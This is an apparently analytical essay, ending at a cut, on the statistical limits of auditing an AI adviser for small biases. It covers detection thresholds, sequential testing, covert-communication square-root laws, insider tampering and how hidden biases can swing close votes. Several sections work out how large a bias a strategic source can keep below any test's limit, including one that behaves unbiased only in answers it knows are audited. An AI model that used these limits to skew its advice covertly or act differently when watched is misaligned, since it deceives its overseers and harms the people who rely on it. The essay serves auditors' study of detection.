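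Comparing the number of significant results with the number expected by chance is called higher criticism, a name coined by the statistician John Tukey. In his example, as Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, retell it, a young psychologist is proud of 11 results significant at the 5% level until a senior colleague points out that the project ran 250 tests. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Donoho and Jin's version makes the comparison at many significance levels and takes the largest standardised excess:

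HC = max over α of √T × (fraction significant at α − α) / √[α(1 − α)],

where T is the number of topics. The auditor doesn't have to choose a cut-off such as 3.5 in advance, or know how many topics are biased and how strongly.

Even the best method has a limit. Let the biased fraction of topics be T^(−β), and let the bias raise each affected tally by √(2r ln T) standard errors. As T grows, detection is possible only if r exceeds

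- β − ½, for β between ½ and ¾;
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between ¾ and 1.

*Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) credits this boundary to Ingster and, independently, Jin. Donoho and Jin prove that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary, while all methods fail below it. For 40 biased topics in 10,000, β is 0.6 and the boundary is 1.36 standard errors per topic. A ten-point bias reaches the boundary with 46 answers per topic. A test based only on the most lopsided topic would need 1.58 standard errors. These figures are limits as the number of topics goes to infinity, so a real audit of 10,000 topics would need more answers.

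The auditor also needs several answers per topic. Mukherjee, Pillai and Lin (2013), in *Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression*, study yes-or-no outcomes, with genetic data as their main application. With one answer per topic, every test is powerless if the biased topics may lean either way, however strong the bias, because a single answer from a topic that is equally likely to lean towards A or B is equivalent to a fair coin toss. When few topics are biased, each of the T topics needs more than about ln T answers, which is roughly nine for 10,000 topics.

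A small number of biased topics is hard to detect when each topic has only a few answers. With three answers per topic, about 2,500 of 10,000 unbiased topics produce three identical answers by chance, with a standard deviation of 43. If the adviser always gives the same recommendation on 40 of the topics, the count rises by only about 30, which is less than one standard deviation. With ten answers per topic, chance produces only about 20 topics with identical answers, and the 40 biased topics raise the total to about 60.

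An auditor with few topics can compensate by collecting more answers on each. Mossel and Roch (2015), in *Distance-based species tree estimation under the coalescent*, found a similar trade-off in reconstructing evolutionary trees, where only a small fraction of genes carry evidence of a brief interval between two splits. If the interval has length f, the number of genes needed is of the order of 1/f² when each gene's sequence is short and 1/f when it is long. For intermediate lengths, the number is proportional to 1/(f²√k), where k is the sequence length, so sequences a hundred times as long reduce the number of genes tenfold but increase the total amount of data tenfold.

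### Testing as the answers come in

An auditor who tests answers as they arrive and stops at the first significant result is more likely to flag an unbiased adviser, because each test is another chance for a false alarm. If the auditor tests at the 5% level after each equal-sized batch, the overall false-alarm rate is 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 37% after a hundred.

If an auditor keeps checking the results indefinitely, the chance of falsely accusing an unbiased adviser rises towards 100%. By the law of the iterated logarithm, an unbiased adviser's excess, measured in standard errors, repeatedly comes close to √(2 ln ln n) as n increases. That quantity grows very slowly but without limit, so the excess eventually passes 1.96 or any other fixed threshold.

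The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals calculated as the data arrive. In a 95% confidence sequence, there is a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at one sample size chosen in advance. The auditor can therefore check the results after each answer. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that the auditor can also use those results to decide when to stop and still control the rate of false alarms. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) constructs such intervals with guarantees that hold at every sample size, not just in large samples.

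The intervals have to be wider. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) notes that their width cannot shrink faster than √(ln ln n / n), compared with √(1/n) for an ordinary interval. The extra factor hardly grows in practice, since ln ln n rises only from 2.3 at 20,000 answers to 3.0 at 200 million.

An audit that uses a confidence sequence to check results repeatedly as answers come in needs a larger sample. A common type, the normal mixture, has a threshold of about 3.0 standard errors at the sample size for which the auditor tunes it. Detecting a one-point bias with 80% power then takes up to 37,500 answers, nearly twice the usual number, though the audit can end much sooner if the bias is larger than expected. Because all the looks share one allowance for error, a sequence with narrower intervals later must have wider ones early on.

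### Five essays or 1,460

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) shows how much the required sample can vary, and what happens when researchers stop at the first significant result. The study compared human marks for nearly 40,000 essays with the marks given by five language models. Bias here is the average difference between the two. For each of 200 combinations of model, trait, instructions and portion of the data, the researchers started with five essays and added five at a time until a 95% confidence interval for the bias excluded zero.

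In most combinations, five essays were enough to reach a significant result, but two combinations never reached one. The biases were often very large. On one set of essays by English learners, the models typically marked about one point too low on a five-point scale.

Detection took the most essays when Llama 3.1 70B, the model that agreed best with human markers, gave one overall mark using a detailed rubric. Its average bias was only −0.05 points on a six-point scale, and detecting it took 515 essays in one portion of the data and 1,460 in the other. With shorter instructions, the same model had a bias of −0.39 points, and 20 essays were enough in both portions. By the inverse-square rule, a bias nearly eight times as large needs about one-sixtieth as many essays, which fits these figures reasonably well.

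Kucia and colleagues did not correct for repeated looks at the data, so their figures are too low for planning an audit. Five differences with the same sign always give an interval that excludes zero. If a marker had no bias and its differences were equally likely to be positive or negative, all five would have the same sign one time in 16, so the false positive rate is already above the 5% standard at the first look. The largest portion of the data allowed more than 3,000 further looks.

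A fixed-sample calculation gives a more realistic number for the slowest case, using the general power formula n = (2.80 × standard deviation / bias)². With the detailed rubric, the model matched the human mark 47% of the time and was off by 0.60 points on average, so the standard deviation of the differences must be at least 0.82 points. An 80% chance of detecting a bias of −0.05 therefore requires at least 2,100 essays. The figures of 515 and 1,460 mark where the running results first happened to cross the threshold.

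A bias this small could also come from errors in the reference marks. Kucia and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single reference mark for each essay and did not model disagreement between human markers. If those marks were 0.05 points too generous on average, the model would have no bias.

### Testing many possible biases in stages

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, corrected for both repeated looks and the number of directions. They searched for features that sway a language model's decisions without appearing in the reasons it gives. Seven models decided on job candidates, loan applications and university admissions. Another language model proposed features that might matter, and the researchers produced two versions of each application that differed in one feature, such as the applicant's gender. They measured bias as the difference in acceptance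 rates between the two versions. (A later section explains how such pairs reduce the sample needed.)

Each search began with 200 applications and roughly doubled the number at each stage, for four to six stages. With 30 to 190 candidate features per model, the Bonferroni correction allowed each feature a false-alarm rate of 0.03% to 0.16%. The O'Brien–Fleming method set much stricter thresholds in the early stages. At a permitted rate of 0.1%, a feature had to reach 6.6 standard errors after a quarter of the data and 4.7 after half, but only 3.3 at the end. The researchers also dropped features that had less than a 1% chance of becoming significant. Together, the two stopping rules saved about a third of the work.

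They calculated the minimum detectable difference on the assumption that the two versions led to different decisions in 20% of pairs.

| Pairs | False-alarm rate of 5% | False-alarm rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 points | 13.1 points |
| 400 | 6.3 points | 9.2 points |
| 800 | 4.4 points | 6.5 points |
| 1,600 | 3.1 points | 4.6 points |

The stricter rate, which corresponds to about 50 candidate features, raises the detection limit by roughly half at each sample size. Keeping the same limit would take slightly more than twice as many pairs.

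The search found 52 biases between 1.5 and 6.0 points, averaging 3.4. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when an added sentence gave the applicant a minority religion instead of a majority one. Many of the 52 are smaller than the limits in the table. They were detected partly because decisions often changed in fewer than 20% of pairs, which reduces random variation. If decisions change in only 5% of pairs, 2,500 pairs are enough to detect a difference of 1.8 points at the 0.1% rate. Some biases below the limit also pass the test by chance.

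Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because the strict thresholds remove borderline cases. But the thresholds tend to make the reported sizes too large, because a bias near the limit passes only if chance has exaggerated it in that sample. The thresholds also leave the list of biases incomplete. The list is further limited to features that the proposing model suggested, so adding more applications would not reveal a bias that was never tested for.

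## How much bias fits below any test's limit

The earlier lower bound on a test's errors also shows how large a bias can stay hidden from every test on a sample of a given size. Rearranged, it limits how far a test's power can exceed its false-alarm rate:

power − false-alarm rate ≤ ε√n.

With a one-point bias and 100 answers, ε√n is 0.1, so a test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most 10 percentage points. The gap is smaller at a 5% false-alarm rate, where the one-sided count, the best test for a lean towards A, detects the bias only 7.4% of the time.

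A bias at this limit equals 0.1/√n. If N decisions rely on the adviser, the aggregate shift is

εN = 0.1 × N/√n.

The formula assumes that the auditor samples answers at random and that the source cannot tell which ones the auditor will read. A source that could tell would give unbiased answers in the sample and recommend A everywhere else, and the limit on undetected bias would not apply.

### 10,000 decisions or 316

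Suppose 10 million decisions rely on the adviser and the auditor reads 10,000 of the answers. A bias of 0.1 percentage points is within the detection limit and shifts 10,000 decisions. If the auditor reads all 10 million answers, the limit falls to about 0.003 percentage points, and a bias of that size shifts 316 decisions.

| Decisions influenced | Shift if 10,000 answers are audited | Shift if 1% are audited | Shift if all are audited |
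|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 3,162 | 316 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 1,000,000 | 31,623 | 3,162 |

With a fixed sample size, the hidden shift grows in proportion to N. When the auditor reads every answer, n equals N and the hidden shift can reach 0.1√N, so a hundred times as many decisions allow only ten times the shift. If the auditor reads a fixed share of the answers, the shift also grows with √N, but a 1% audit allows ten times the shift that a full audit does. No audit can hold the shift to a fixed number of decisions as N grows, because even a full audit can miss a shift of 0.1√N.

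Of the two shifts given for 10 million decisions, only the larger could be detected from the adviser's answers. An unbiased adviser's tally over 10 million answers has a standard deviation of 1,581. A shift of 316 is a fifth of that, which is too small for anyone to detect. A shift of 10,000 is 6.3 standard deviations, and an auditor who read 1.55 million of the answers would have an 80% chance of detecting it.

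The choice of 0.1 assumes that a 7.4% chance of detection is acceptable. If 26% were acceptable, a source could have five times the bias, which would shift 50,000 decisions under the smaller audit or 1,581 under the full one.

### Why a constant bias shifts the most

A source might instead lean heavily in a few answers and not at all in the others. Let εᵢ be the bias in answer i. Relative entropy adds up over independent answers, so n answers provide about 2Σεᵢ² of evidence while shifting Σεᵢ decisions. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects the two sums:

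(Σεᵢ)² ≤ n × Σεᵢ²,

with equality only if every εᵢ is the same. For a total evidence of E, the shift is therefore at most √(nE/2), and only a constant bias reaches that maximum. The 10-point limit corresponds to E = 0.02, which for 10 million answers gives 316 decisions again.

Spreading a bias over more answers shifts more decisions for the same amount of evidence, because evidence grows with the square of the bias and the shift grows only in proportion to it. A one-point bias in each of four answers shifts as many decisions as a four-point bias in one of them, but the four-point bias provides four times as much evidence. If the source biases only a fraction f of its answers, the shift it can achieve for the same evidence is multiplied by √f. With the bias in 1% of the answers, it could shift about 32 decisions instead of 316.

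This comparison assumes that the auditor knows which answers might carry the bias. If the source picks them at random and each answer concerns a new topic, a ten-point bias in 1% of the answers produces exactly the same distribution as a 0.1-point bias in all of them. Concentrating the bias then neither helps nor hurts the source. (With several answers per topic, an auditor can find the affected topics by tallying each one separately.)

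The baseline may differ from question to question. If a question's baseline is p, a bias of ε provides about ε²/[2p(1 − p)] of evidence. The largest total shift that stays below the detection limit comes from making the bias on each question proportional to p(1 − p). A question with a baseline of 90% would then get 36% as much bias as an evenly balanced one, with a baseline of 50%. An auditor planning for a strategic source therefore gains most from reading answers to evenly balanced questions.

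A limit on total evidence is stricter than a limit on the chance of detection. For example, a source could choose once, at the start, either to be unbiased (with 90% probability) or to recommend A every time. No test's chance of detecting this source is more than 10 percentage points above the false-alarm rate, yet the source shifts 500,000 of 10 million decisions on average. Any auditor would notice an adviser that always recommends A, so the source escapes detection only when it is unbiased. The figure of 316 is a limit for sources that avoid detection even when they are biased, and an auditor also needs a way to stop or undo the damage from a source that risks detection.

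### A bias that never becomes certain to be detected

If the adviser continues indefinitely and the auditor reads every answer, any constant bias is certain to come to light eventually, because the evidence of 2nε² grows without limit. A shrinking bias may not. In 1948 the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani proved a theorem about infinite sequences of independent observations that allows only two outcomes. For the adviser, the outcome depends on the sum of the squared biases:

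- If Σεᵢ² is infinite, some test on the whole sequence identifies the bias with certainty.
- If Σεᵢ² is finite, and no single answer is certain in advance, no test ever does.

The sum of the biases can be infinite even when the sum of their squares is finite. For example, a source could bias answer i by 10/i percentage points, which is 10 points in the first answer, 5 in the second and 3.3 in the third. With the biases written as fractions, their squares add up to 0.016, so no test's power exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than 13 points, however many answers it uses. The total shift in decisions has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that it reaches only 1.7 decisions after 10 million answers.

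A bias that declines more slowly shifts more decisions. If it starts at 4.2 points and shrinks in proportion to 1/i^0.6, where i is the number of the decision, it stays within the 10-point limit however many decisions are tested, and it shifts about 67 of the first 10 million. A constant bias chosen for an audit of exactly 10 million decisions could shift 316 of them within the same limit.

A bias proportional to 1/√i is the borderline case, because the sum of its squares grows without limit, but only logarithmically. If such a bias starts at 10 percentage points, detection is certain in the limit, but an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 10^67 answers. Kakutani's theorem therefore determines whether detection eventually becomes certain, but not whether it happens within a practical number of answers.

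The theorem also requires the answers to be independent. *A Phase Transition in Random Coin Tossing* studies a biased coin that replaces a fair one at hidden times, separated by gaps of random length. Let uₙ be the chance that the biased coin is in use at toss n. The average bias at that toss is proportional to uₙ, so if the tosses were independent, detection would depend only on whether Σuₙ² is finite. Harris and Keane had already proved that the bias is certain to be detected if the sum is infinite, and that a small enough bias never becomes certain to be detected if the sum is finite. The newer paper proves that for some patterns of timing there is a critical bias, above which detection is certain even though the sum is finite. Uses of the biased coin tend to cluster, which gives the observer extra evidence. But if uₙ falls at least as fast as 1/n, even a coin that always lands heads at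 the hidden times never becomes certain to be detected.

### The square-root law for hidden radio signals

The same limit applies when a sender wants to pass a message by radio to a receiver without an observer noticing the transmission. The observer always hears background noise and has to decide whether there is slightly more of it than usual. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved what they called the square root law. In n uses of the channel, the sender can reliably convey on the order of √n bits while keeping the sum of the observer's false-alarm and miss rates as close to 1 as the sender likes.

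Their proof follows the same steps as the bound for the adviser. The signal is positive as often as negative, so it leaves the average reading unchanged but raises the variance from σ², the power of the noise, to σ² + P, where P is the power of the signal. The relative entropy per reading is about P²/(4σ⁴), which is again a square. Pinsker's inequality then gives

power of the observer's test − false-alarm rate ≤ (P/2σ²) × √(n/2).

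To keep the gap within 10 points, the sender must limit P to about 0.28σ²/√n. A weak signal carries information in proportion to its power, so n readings carry a total proportional to nP, which grows with √n when P is at this limit. If the receiver and the observer have equally noisy equipment, the construction conveys up to about 100 bits in a million readings and 1,000 bits in 100 million. The signal's power corresponds to the adviser's bias, and the number of bits corresponds to the aggregate shift.

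Steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary images or files, is an even closer parallel. Under its square-root law, the sender can safely alter about √n of a file's n symbols, just as the adviser can shift about √N of N decisions. Bash and colleagues trace both laws to the fact that relative entropy grows with the square of a small change.

The radio law rests on three assumptions:

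- The observer's readings contain noise that the observer cannot control.
- The sender knows a minimum level for that noise. Without one, the number of bits has to grow more slowly than √n.
- The sender and receiver share a secret codebook in advance. The observer may know everything else, including the signal's power and how the sender generated the codebook.

A biased adviser does not need the third assumption, because nobody has to decode the bias for it to affect decisions.

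Bash and colleagues also proved the converse. If the sender tries to convey more than the order of √n bits, then as n grows, either the observer detects the transmission with almost no errors or the receiver cannot decode it reliably. To detect it, the observer only needs to average the power of the readings and compare the result with a threshold. This average fluctuates in proportion to 1/√n, so a signal whose power shrinks more slowly than that eventually becomes detectable, and a weaker signal cannot carry the extra bits.

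The limit of √n bits still holds when the signal's strength at the observer varies randomly from one block of readings to the next. Ramtin, Goeckel and Towsley (2024) proved this in *Fundamental Scaling Laws of Covert Communication in the Presence of Block Fading*, even for an observer who does not know what distribution the signal would have. They had expected the variation to hinder the observer enough to raise the limit. In their simulations, the sum of the observer's two error rates rose from 0.01 to 1 as the sender cut its power more steeply with n, and the rise occurred near the point where power falls as 1/√n.

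### A test of the law with four radios

Bali, Bailey and colleagues (2025) ran what they believe is the first test of the law at radio frequencies, reported in *Experimental Validation of Provably Covert Communication Using Software-Defined Radio*. They used shielded cable to connect four radios, which served as a sender, a receiver, an observer and a generator of artificial noise. They ran 1,000 trials at each of eight transmission times between about 0.5 and 5.6 seconds.

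Digital radios cannot transmit arbitrarily weak pulses, so the sender could not turn down the power as the law requires. Instead, it sent pulses of fixed strength in a few randomly chosen time slots that only it and the receiver knew in advance. It used about one slot in 1,500 in the shortest transmissions, and the law allowed only about one in 5,100 in the longest. A bias can be concentrated in secretly chosen answers in the same way.

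The team set the limit so that the observer's error rate, averaged over false alarms and misses, would be at least 43%, compared with 50% for guessing. The observer knew the exact start time, the shape of the pulses and the properties of the channel. When the sender followed the square-root law, the number of bits grew with the square root of the transmission time and the observer's error rate stayed constant. When the sender kept using the same share of slots in longer transmissions, the number of bits grew in proportion to the time, but the best detector's error rate fell steadily.

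A second detector, which measured only total power, performed poorly even against the careless sender, but it succeeded in a separate experiment where the sender used more slots. The square-root limit protects a source from every test, but a weak test may still miss a source that exceeds the limit. An auditor's choice of test therefore matters most for biases above the limit.

The experiment confirms the theory in conditions built to match it. The noise was artificial and steady, the signal travelled through a cable instead of open air, all the radios shared a clock, and an openly detectable signal marked the start of each trial. The sender's equipment also leaked a little power at other frequencies, even when it was supposed to be silent. Bali and colleagues plan to repeat the test wirelessly with natural noise, which the observer would know less about.

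### An observer who does not know the noise level

The law can fail in the sender's favour if the observer knows only that the noise power lies within some range. A reading slightly above the middle of that range could then come from a hidden signal or from higher noise. Taking more readings gives the observer a more precise measure of the total power, but does not show how much of it is noise. The sender can therefore transmit at a constant power instead of one that shrinks as n grows, and the number of hidden bits grows in proportion to n.

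An uncertain baseline hides the adviser's bias in the same way. If the baseline is known only to within one percentage point either way, a bias just under one point can shift nearly 100,000 of 10 million decisions without being detected, compared with 316 if the auditor reads everything and knows the baseline exactly.

A source that does not know where the fair rate lies within the auditor's range risks detection. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) treats the noise level as random and finds that hidden communication is possible at a constant rate with a low probability of detection, but that the rate falls to zero as that probability does. Suppose the fair rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 49% to 51%. A bias of 0.2 percentage points then has a 10% chance of pushing the adviser's rate above 51%, where a long audit is certain to detect it. That bias shifts 20,000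 of 10 million decisions. Cutting the risk to 1% requires cutting the bias to 0.02 points, which shifts only 2,000.

The advantage also depends on the observer being unable to learn the noise level. According to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), the first results of this kind limited the observer to comparing received power with a threshold, and the gain disappears if the observer can measure the noise while the sender is silent. A third party whose interference varies randomly in strength restores the gain against any detector, because past measurements are then a poor guide to the present noise. An auditor can similarly estimate the baseline from a period when the adviser had no reason to favour A, but only if the mix of cases has not changed since. Bali and colleagues urge caution about such results because transmissions that exceed the square-root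 limit become detectable again if the channel carries a continuous signal instead of separate readings.

*From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) describes two other ways to achieve a constant rate. In the first, the sender knows the observer's fixed threshold and stays below it. Similarly, if an auditor announced that they would investigate only when the share of A exceeded 51%, a bias just under one point would escape investigation even if the auditor read every answer. In the second, the sender uses a mixture of signals that the receiver can tell apart but that gives the observer readings with exactly the same distribution as silence, so no test on those readings can detect the transmission.

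### A source that sees the outcomes before altering them

A source can also match the unbiased distribution if it sees the random outcomes first. The usual bounds assume that the source fixes its bias in advance and that each answer is then drawn at random. *Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection* (2026) uses "outsider" for an adversary who must choose before seeing the sample and "insider" for one who chooses after seeing it.

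Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, worked out how much more an insider can change. The data are n independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The insider sees them all, then can leave each number alone or raise or lower it by a fixed amount a. The tester knows a and which changes are possible, and has to decide whether anyone altered the data.

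The answer depends on the fraction of numbers that the adversary leaves alone. Smirnov gives a threshold for it, which for moderate values of a is very nearly

G(a) ≈ (4/π) × e^(−π²/(2a²)).

A large enough sample reveals the tampering if the adversary leaves less than a fraction G(a) of the numbers unchanged, but an adversary allowed to leave slightly more than G(a) unchanged can defeat every test. G(a) is 37% for changes of two standard deviations but only 0.9% for changes of one, so an adversary could move 99% of the numbers by a full standard deviation without any test detecting it.

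The adversary replaces each number with a randomly chosen neighbour, using probabilities that depend on the number's value. Smirnov chooses these probabilities so that the altered numbers are still an independent sample from the same normal distribution. Knowing the method therefore doesn't help the tester detect the change, and the adversary can use it without knowing which test will be run.

If the adversary has to change every number, an insider can still make changes proportional to 1/√(ln n), while an outsider has to keep them to about n^(−1/4). With 10 million numbers, an insider could move every one by half a standard deviation, and no test's power would exceed its false-alarm rate by more than about 3.4 percentage points. An outsider's changes would have to be on the scale of 0.018 standard deviations. These changes add to the variance, as a radio signal does. The limit on the signal's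 power scales as 1/√n, and the limit on the size of the changes scales as its square root, n^(−1/4).

*Can we spot a fake?* (Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin, 2024) gives a simpler example of an insider. An adversary who may change the sample by up to a certain amount can reverse the sign of every number by subtracting twice its value. The normal distribution is symmetric, so the result looks like any other sample. A much larger change would be detected because it would make the numbers too big overall.

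These results do not allow a larger directional bias. If the altered data have the same distribution as the originals, they also have the same average, so the changes in one direction cancel those in the other. A formula by Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan extends this to alterations that change the distribution. If an unbiased adviser's answers would be independent, the expected shift over n answers is at most √(nE/2), where E is the relative entropy of the whole altered sequence from an unbiased one. The same limit applies to a constant bias, and it holds however the source chooses its answers and whatever it sees before choosing them.

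An insider can change which cases receive which answer. Smirnov proves a version of this for coins. If an honest coin lands heads with probability p, above one half, a tester can detect the tampering when the adversary leaves less than a fraction 2p − 1 of the tosses alone. For an adviser with a baseline of 60%, that fraction is 20%. A source that saw the unbiased recommendations first could change every B to A and two-thirds of the A recommendations to B. This would reverse 80% of the advice, but each answer would still be A with a probability of 60%, independently of the others. An auditor could not detect the changes from the tally or order of the answers, but could detect them by comparing each answer with the right recommendation for that case.

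## When an undetectable bias changes the outcome

A bias that an audit misses can still matter, depending on how the affected decisions combine. In a close vote, a bias that the usual test would miss five times out of six can decide the result.

### An 84% chance of winning and a 17% chance of detection

Suppose N voters choose between A and B. Each consults the adviser separately and votes as it recommends, so the votes are independent, and an unbiased adviser would split them evenly. A bias of ε puts A's expected tally 2ε√N standard deviations above half, which is also the strength of the signal in an audit of all N votes. A then wins unless chance lowers its tally by more than that. The tally is close to normally distributed, so

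chance of a majority for A = Φ(2ε√N),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable falls less than x standard deviations above its mean.

The same quantity therefore determines both A's chance of winning and the auditor's chance of detecting the bias from the votes. But A wins with any excess over half, while the two-sided test at the 5% level requires an excess of 1.96 standard deviations.

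With 10,000 votes, a bias of half a percentage point toward A adds 50 votes to A's total on average. The standard deviation is also 50 votes, so the signal (the average shift divided by the standard deviation) is 1. The bias raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 84%, but a test on the same votes detects it only 17% of the time.

| Bias | Signal (2ε√N) | Chance that A wins | Chance of detection |
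|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 5% (false alarms) |
| 0.1 point | 0.2 | 58% | 5.5% |
| 0.25 points | 0.5 | 69% | 8% |
| 0.5 points | 1.0 | 84% | 17% |
| 1 point | 2.0 | 97.7% | 52% |
| 1.4 points | 2.8 | 99.7% | 80% |

By the time the bias reaches the minimum detectable size, in the last row, A is almost certain to win.

An auditor who accused the adviser every time A won would catch the half-point bias 84% of the time, but would also accuse an unbiased adviser half the time. The vote is in effect a test with a 50% false-alarm rate, so the limit on every test applies to it, and a bias can raise A's chance of winning by at most ε√N. A bias within the 10-point limit from the previous section raises A's chance by no more than 10 points. A half-point bias is above that limit, but the usual test misses it because the test is designed to avoid false accusations.

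This protection disappears if the auditor reads only a sample. Suppose a million people vote and the auditor examines 10,000 votes. A bias of 0.1 points is within the 10-point limit for that sample, but over all million votes the signal is 2, and A wins 97.7% of the time.

### The same bias in a 52–48 contest

A half-point bias rarely changes the outcome if the voters are already split 52–48. Suppose that without the bias each of the 10,000 voters would choose B with a probability of 52%. A then expects 4,800 votes, four standard deviations short of half, and has about a 0.003% chance of winning. The bias raises A's expected tally to 4,850, three standard deviations short of half, and its chance of winning to 0.13%. If the split favours A instead, A wins practically every time with or without the bias.

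The bias can change the outcome when the gap is smaller. If B leads by 50.3% to 49.7%, the same half-point shift toward A raises A's chance of winning from 27% to 66%. In a very large electorate of independent voters, the side with the underlying majority almost always wins, so a bias reverses the result only if it is larger than the amount by which that majority exceeds 50%.

Lago, Castellana and Nemše (2026), in *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems*, analyse this distance for panels that vote on whether to accept an answer. They work at GenLayer Labs, which studies such panels of language models. They call the distance "clarity" and find that the panel size needed to reproduce the underlying majority grows with the inverse square of clarity. A larger panel does not help against members who always vote for the wrong side. If 1% of members do so, the honest members must vote for the right side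 at least 50.505% of the time, or even a huge panel will tend to decide wrongly. In an evenly split electorate, 1% of voters who always choose A have the same effect as a half-point bias.

### What correlation between voters does

Real voters hear the same news and respond to the same events, so their votes are correlated. If any two votes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the tally grows by the design effect, 1 + (N − 1)ρ, and A's chance of winning becomes approximately

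Φ(2ε√N / √[1 + (N − 1)ρ]).

Suppose a shared swing moves everyone's probability of choosing A up or down, with a standard deviation of two points. The correlation between any two votes is then 0.0016, which is enough to make the 10,000 votes only as informative as about 590 independent ones. With this swing, the half-point bias raises A's chance of winning to 60% instead of 84%, and the auditor's chance of detecting the bias falls from 17% to 6%.

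As N grows, A's chance of winning approaches Φ(2ε/√ρ), which is still 60% here. With a million independent votes, the same bias would make A's victory practically certain. At the extreme, all the voters follow a single recommendation from the adviser, so the electorate makes only one decision and A wins 50.5% of the time.

The calculation has a counterpart in Condorcet's jury theorem. If jurors are each slightly more likely to be right than wrong and vote independently, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict. Correlation between votes weakens that conclusion, just as it weakens the effect of a bias. Lago and colleagues cite an estimate by Kohli that nine language models in one panel provided only about as much information as two independent votes. By the usual formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.44.

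### Totals, thresholds and compounding

In many cases the harm adds up across individual decisions instead of depending on a vote. If the adviser recommends purchases and each one moved to A costs the customer an extra $20, a half-point bias costs customers $1,000 over 10,000 purchases and $1 million over 10 million. This harm is proportional to ε, so halving the bias only halves the harm, but it makes the audit four times as long. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* argues that a small systematic bias in language models can matter when it recurs in billions of daily interactions. The total harm still depends on how much each affected interaction matters.

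A small bias changes the winner of a contest only when the vote is close, and most contests are not close enough. Over many contests, though, the reversals add up. Suppose 1,000 separate contests have underlying splits that vary around 50–50 with a standard deviation of ten points. A half-point bias toward A in all of them gives A about 520 victories instead of 500, so it changes about 20 results. An auditor who knows only that the splits should average 50–50 would probably miss the bias. The auditor has a 35% chance of detecting it from A's average share of the vote, because that average has a standard error of 0.32 points.

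Repeated choices can compound a bias. Suppose the adviser learns from earlier customers, and each round it multiplies the previous round's odds of choosing A by 1.02, which turns 50% into 50.5%. Apart from chance variation, the share of A reaches 55% after ten rounds and 88% after a hundred, although no round raises it by more than half a point. An auditor who compares each round of 10,000 decisions only with the one before has an 11% chance of noticing the first step. Comparing the tenth round with the original 50% is far more revealing, because the five-point gap is about three times the random variation that would have built up from copying without the bias. An auditor who keeps updating the baseline to match recent behaviour therefore loses the best evidence of a compounding bias.

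A bias can shrink as it passes from one stage to the next. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They then saw a biased algorithm's answer and could change their own, which they did in 32.7% of the trials in which the algorithm disagreed with them and 0.3% of those in which it agreed. If people yield equally often in both directions, an algorithm that gives one answer ten percentage points more often than its users do would shift their final answers by about 3.3 points. An algorithm that learned from those answers would have to exaggerate this shift more than threefold for the bias to grow in the next round.

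### Fox News and a margin of 537 votes

The best-known measured case of a small shift where a threshold decides the outcome is the arrival of Fox News, a conservative television channel. Cable companies added it in about 20% of American towns between October 1996 and November 2000. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan used data from 9,256 towns in 28 states to compare how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed from 1996 to 2000 in towns with and without the channel.

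Fox News tended to enter larger markets, so simply comparing towns with and without the channel would mislead. "The Fox News Effect" therefore compared towns in the same congressional district or county, and adjusted for demographics and the size of the cable system. After these adjustments, earlier voting patterns did not predict which towns had Fox News. The paper also found no "effect" of the channel on voting changes that occurred before it existed.

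The estimated gain for Republicans was 0.42 percentage points in the comparison within districts (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.72) and 0.69 points in the comparison within counties (0.41 to 0.97). Using a midpoint of 0.55 points, and allowing for the share of the population that could receive the channel, DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that it moved about 200,000 votes nationwide. Their estimate for Florida is 10,757 votes, and George W. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537.

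A far smaller effect would have been enough to decide Florida. If every affected voter switched from Al Gore to Bush, it would have taken 269 switches, an effect of 0.014 percentage points among the voters Fox News could reach. The within-district comparison has a standard error of 0.15 points, so its minimum detectable effect is about 0.42 points. By the inverse-square rule, detecting an effect of 0.014 points would take over eight million towns. But in such a close election, many other small influences could also have been decisive. The Florida figure assumes that the channel had the same effect there as in the sample.

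The estimate also depends on the method. An earlier draft, which found no effect, gave small towns the same weight as large ones, included several hundred towns with doubtful data and left out four states. The first two choices lowered the estimates by about 0.5 points in total, roughly the size of the effect. DellaVigna and Kaplan give good reasons for preferring the later method, but the difference shows that uncertainty about the right comparison can matter as much as sampling error.

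The small shift in votes came from a large slant. The authors cite an index that places the channel's main news programme well to the right of its competitors, and they estimate that the channel persuaded between 3% and 28% of its non-Republican viewers, depending on how they measured the audience. They argue that the slant should have been clear to viewers by 2000. The study shows that an open bias can have a small and decisive effect on a vote total, but it provides no evidence about how well a concealed bias would persuade.

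### Profitable advertising that experiments cannot measure

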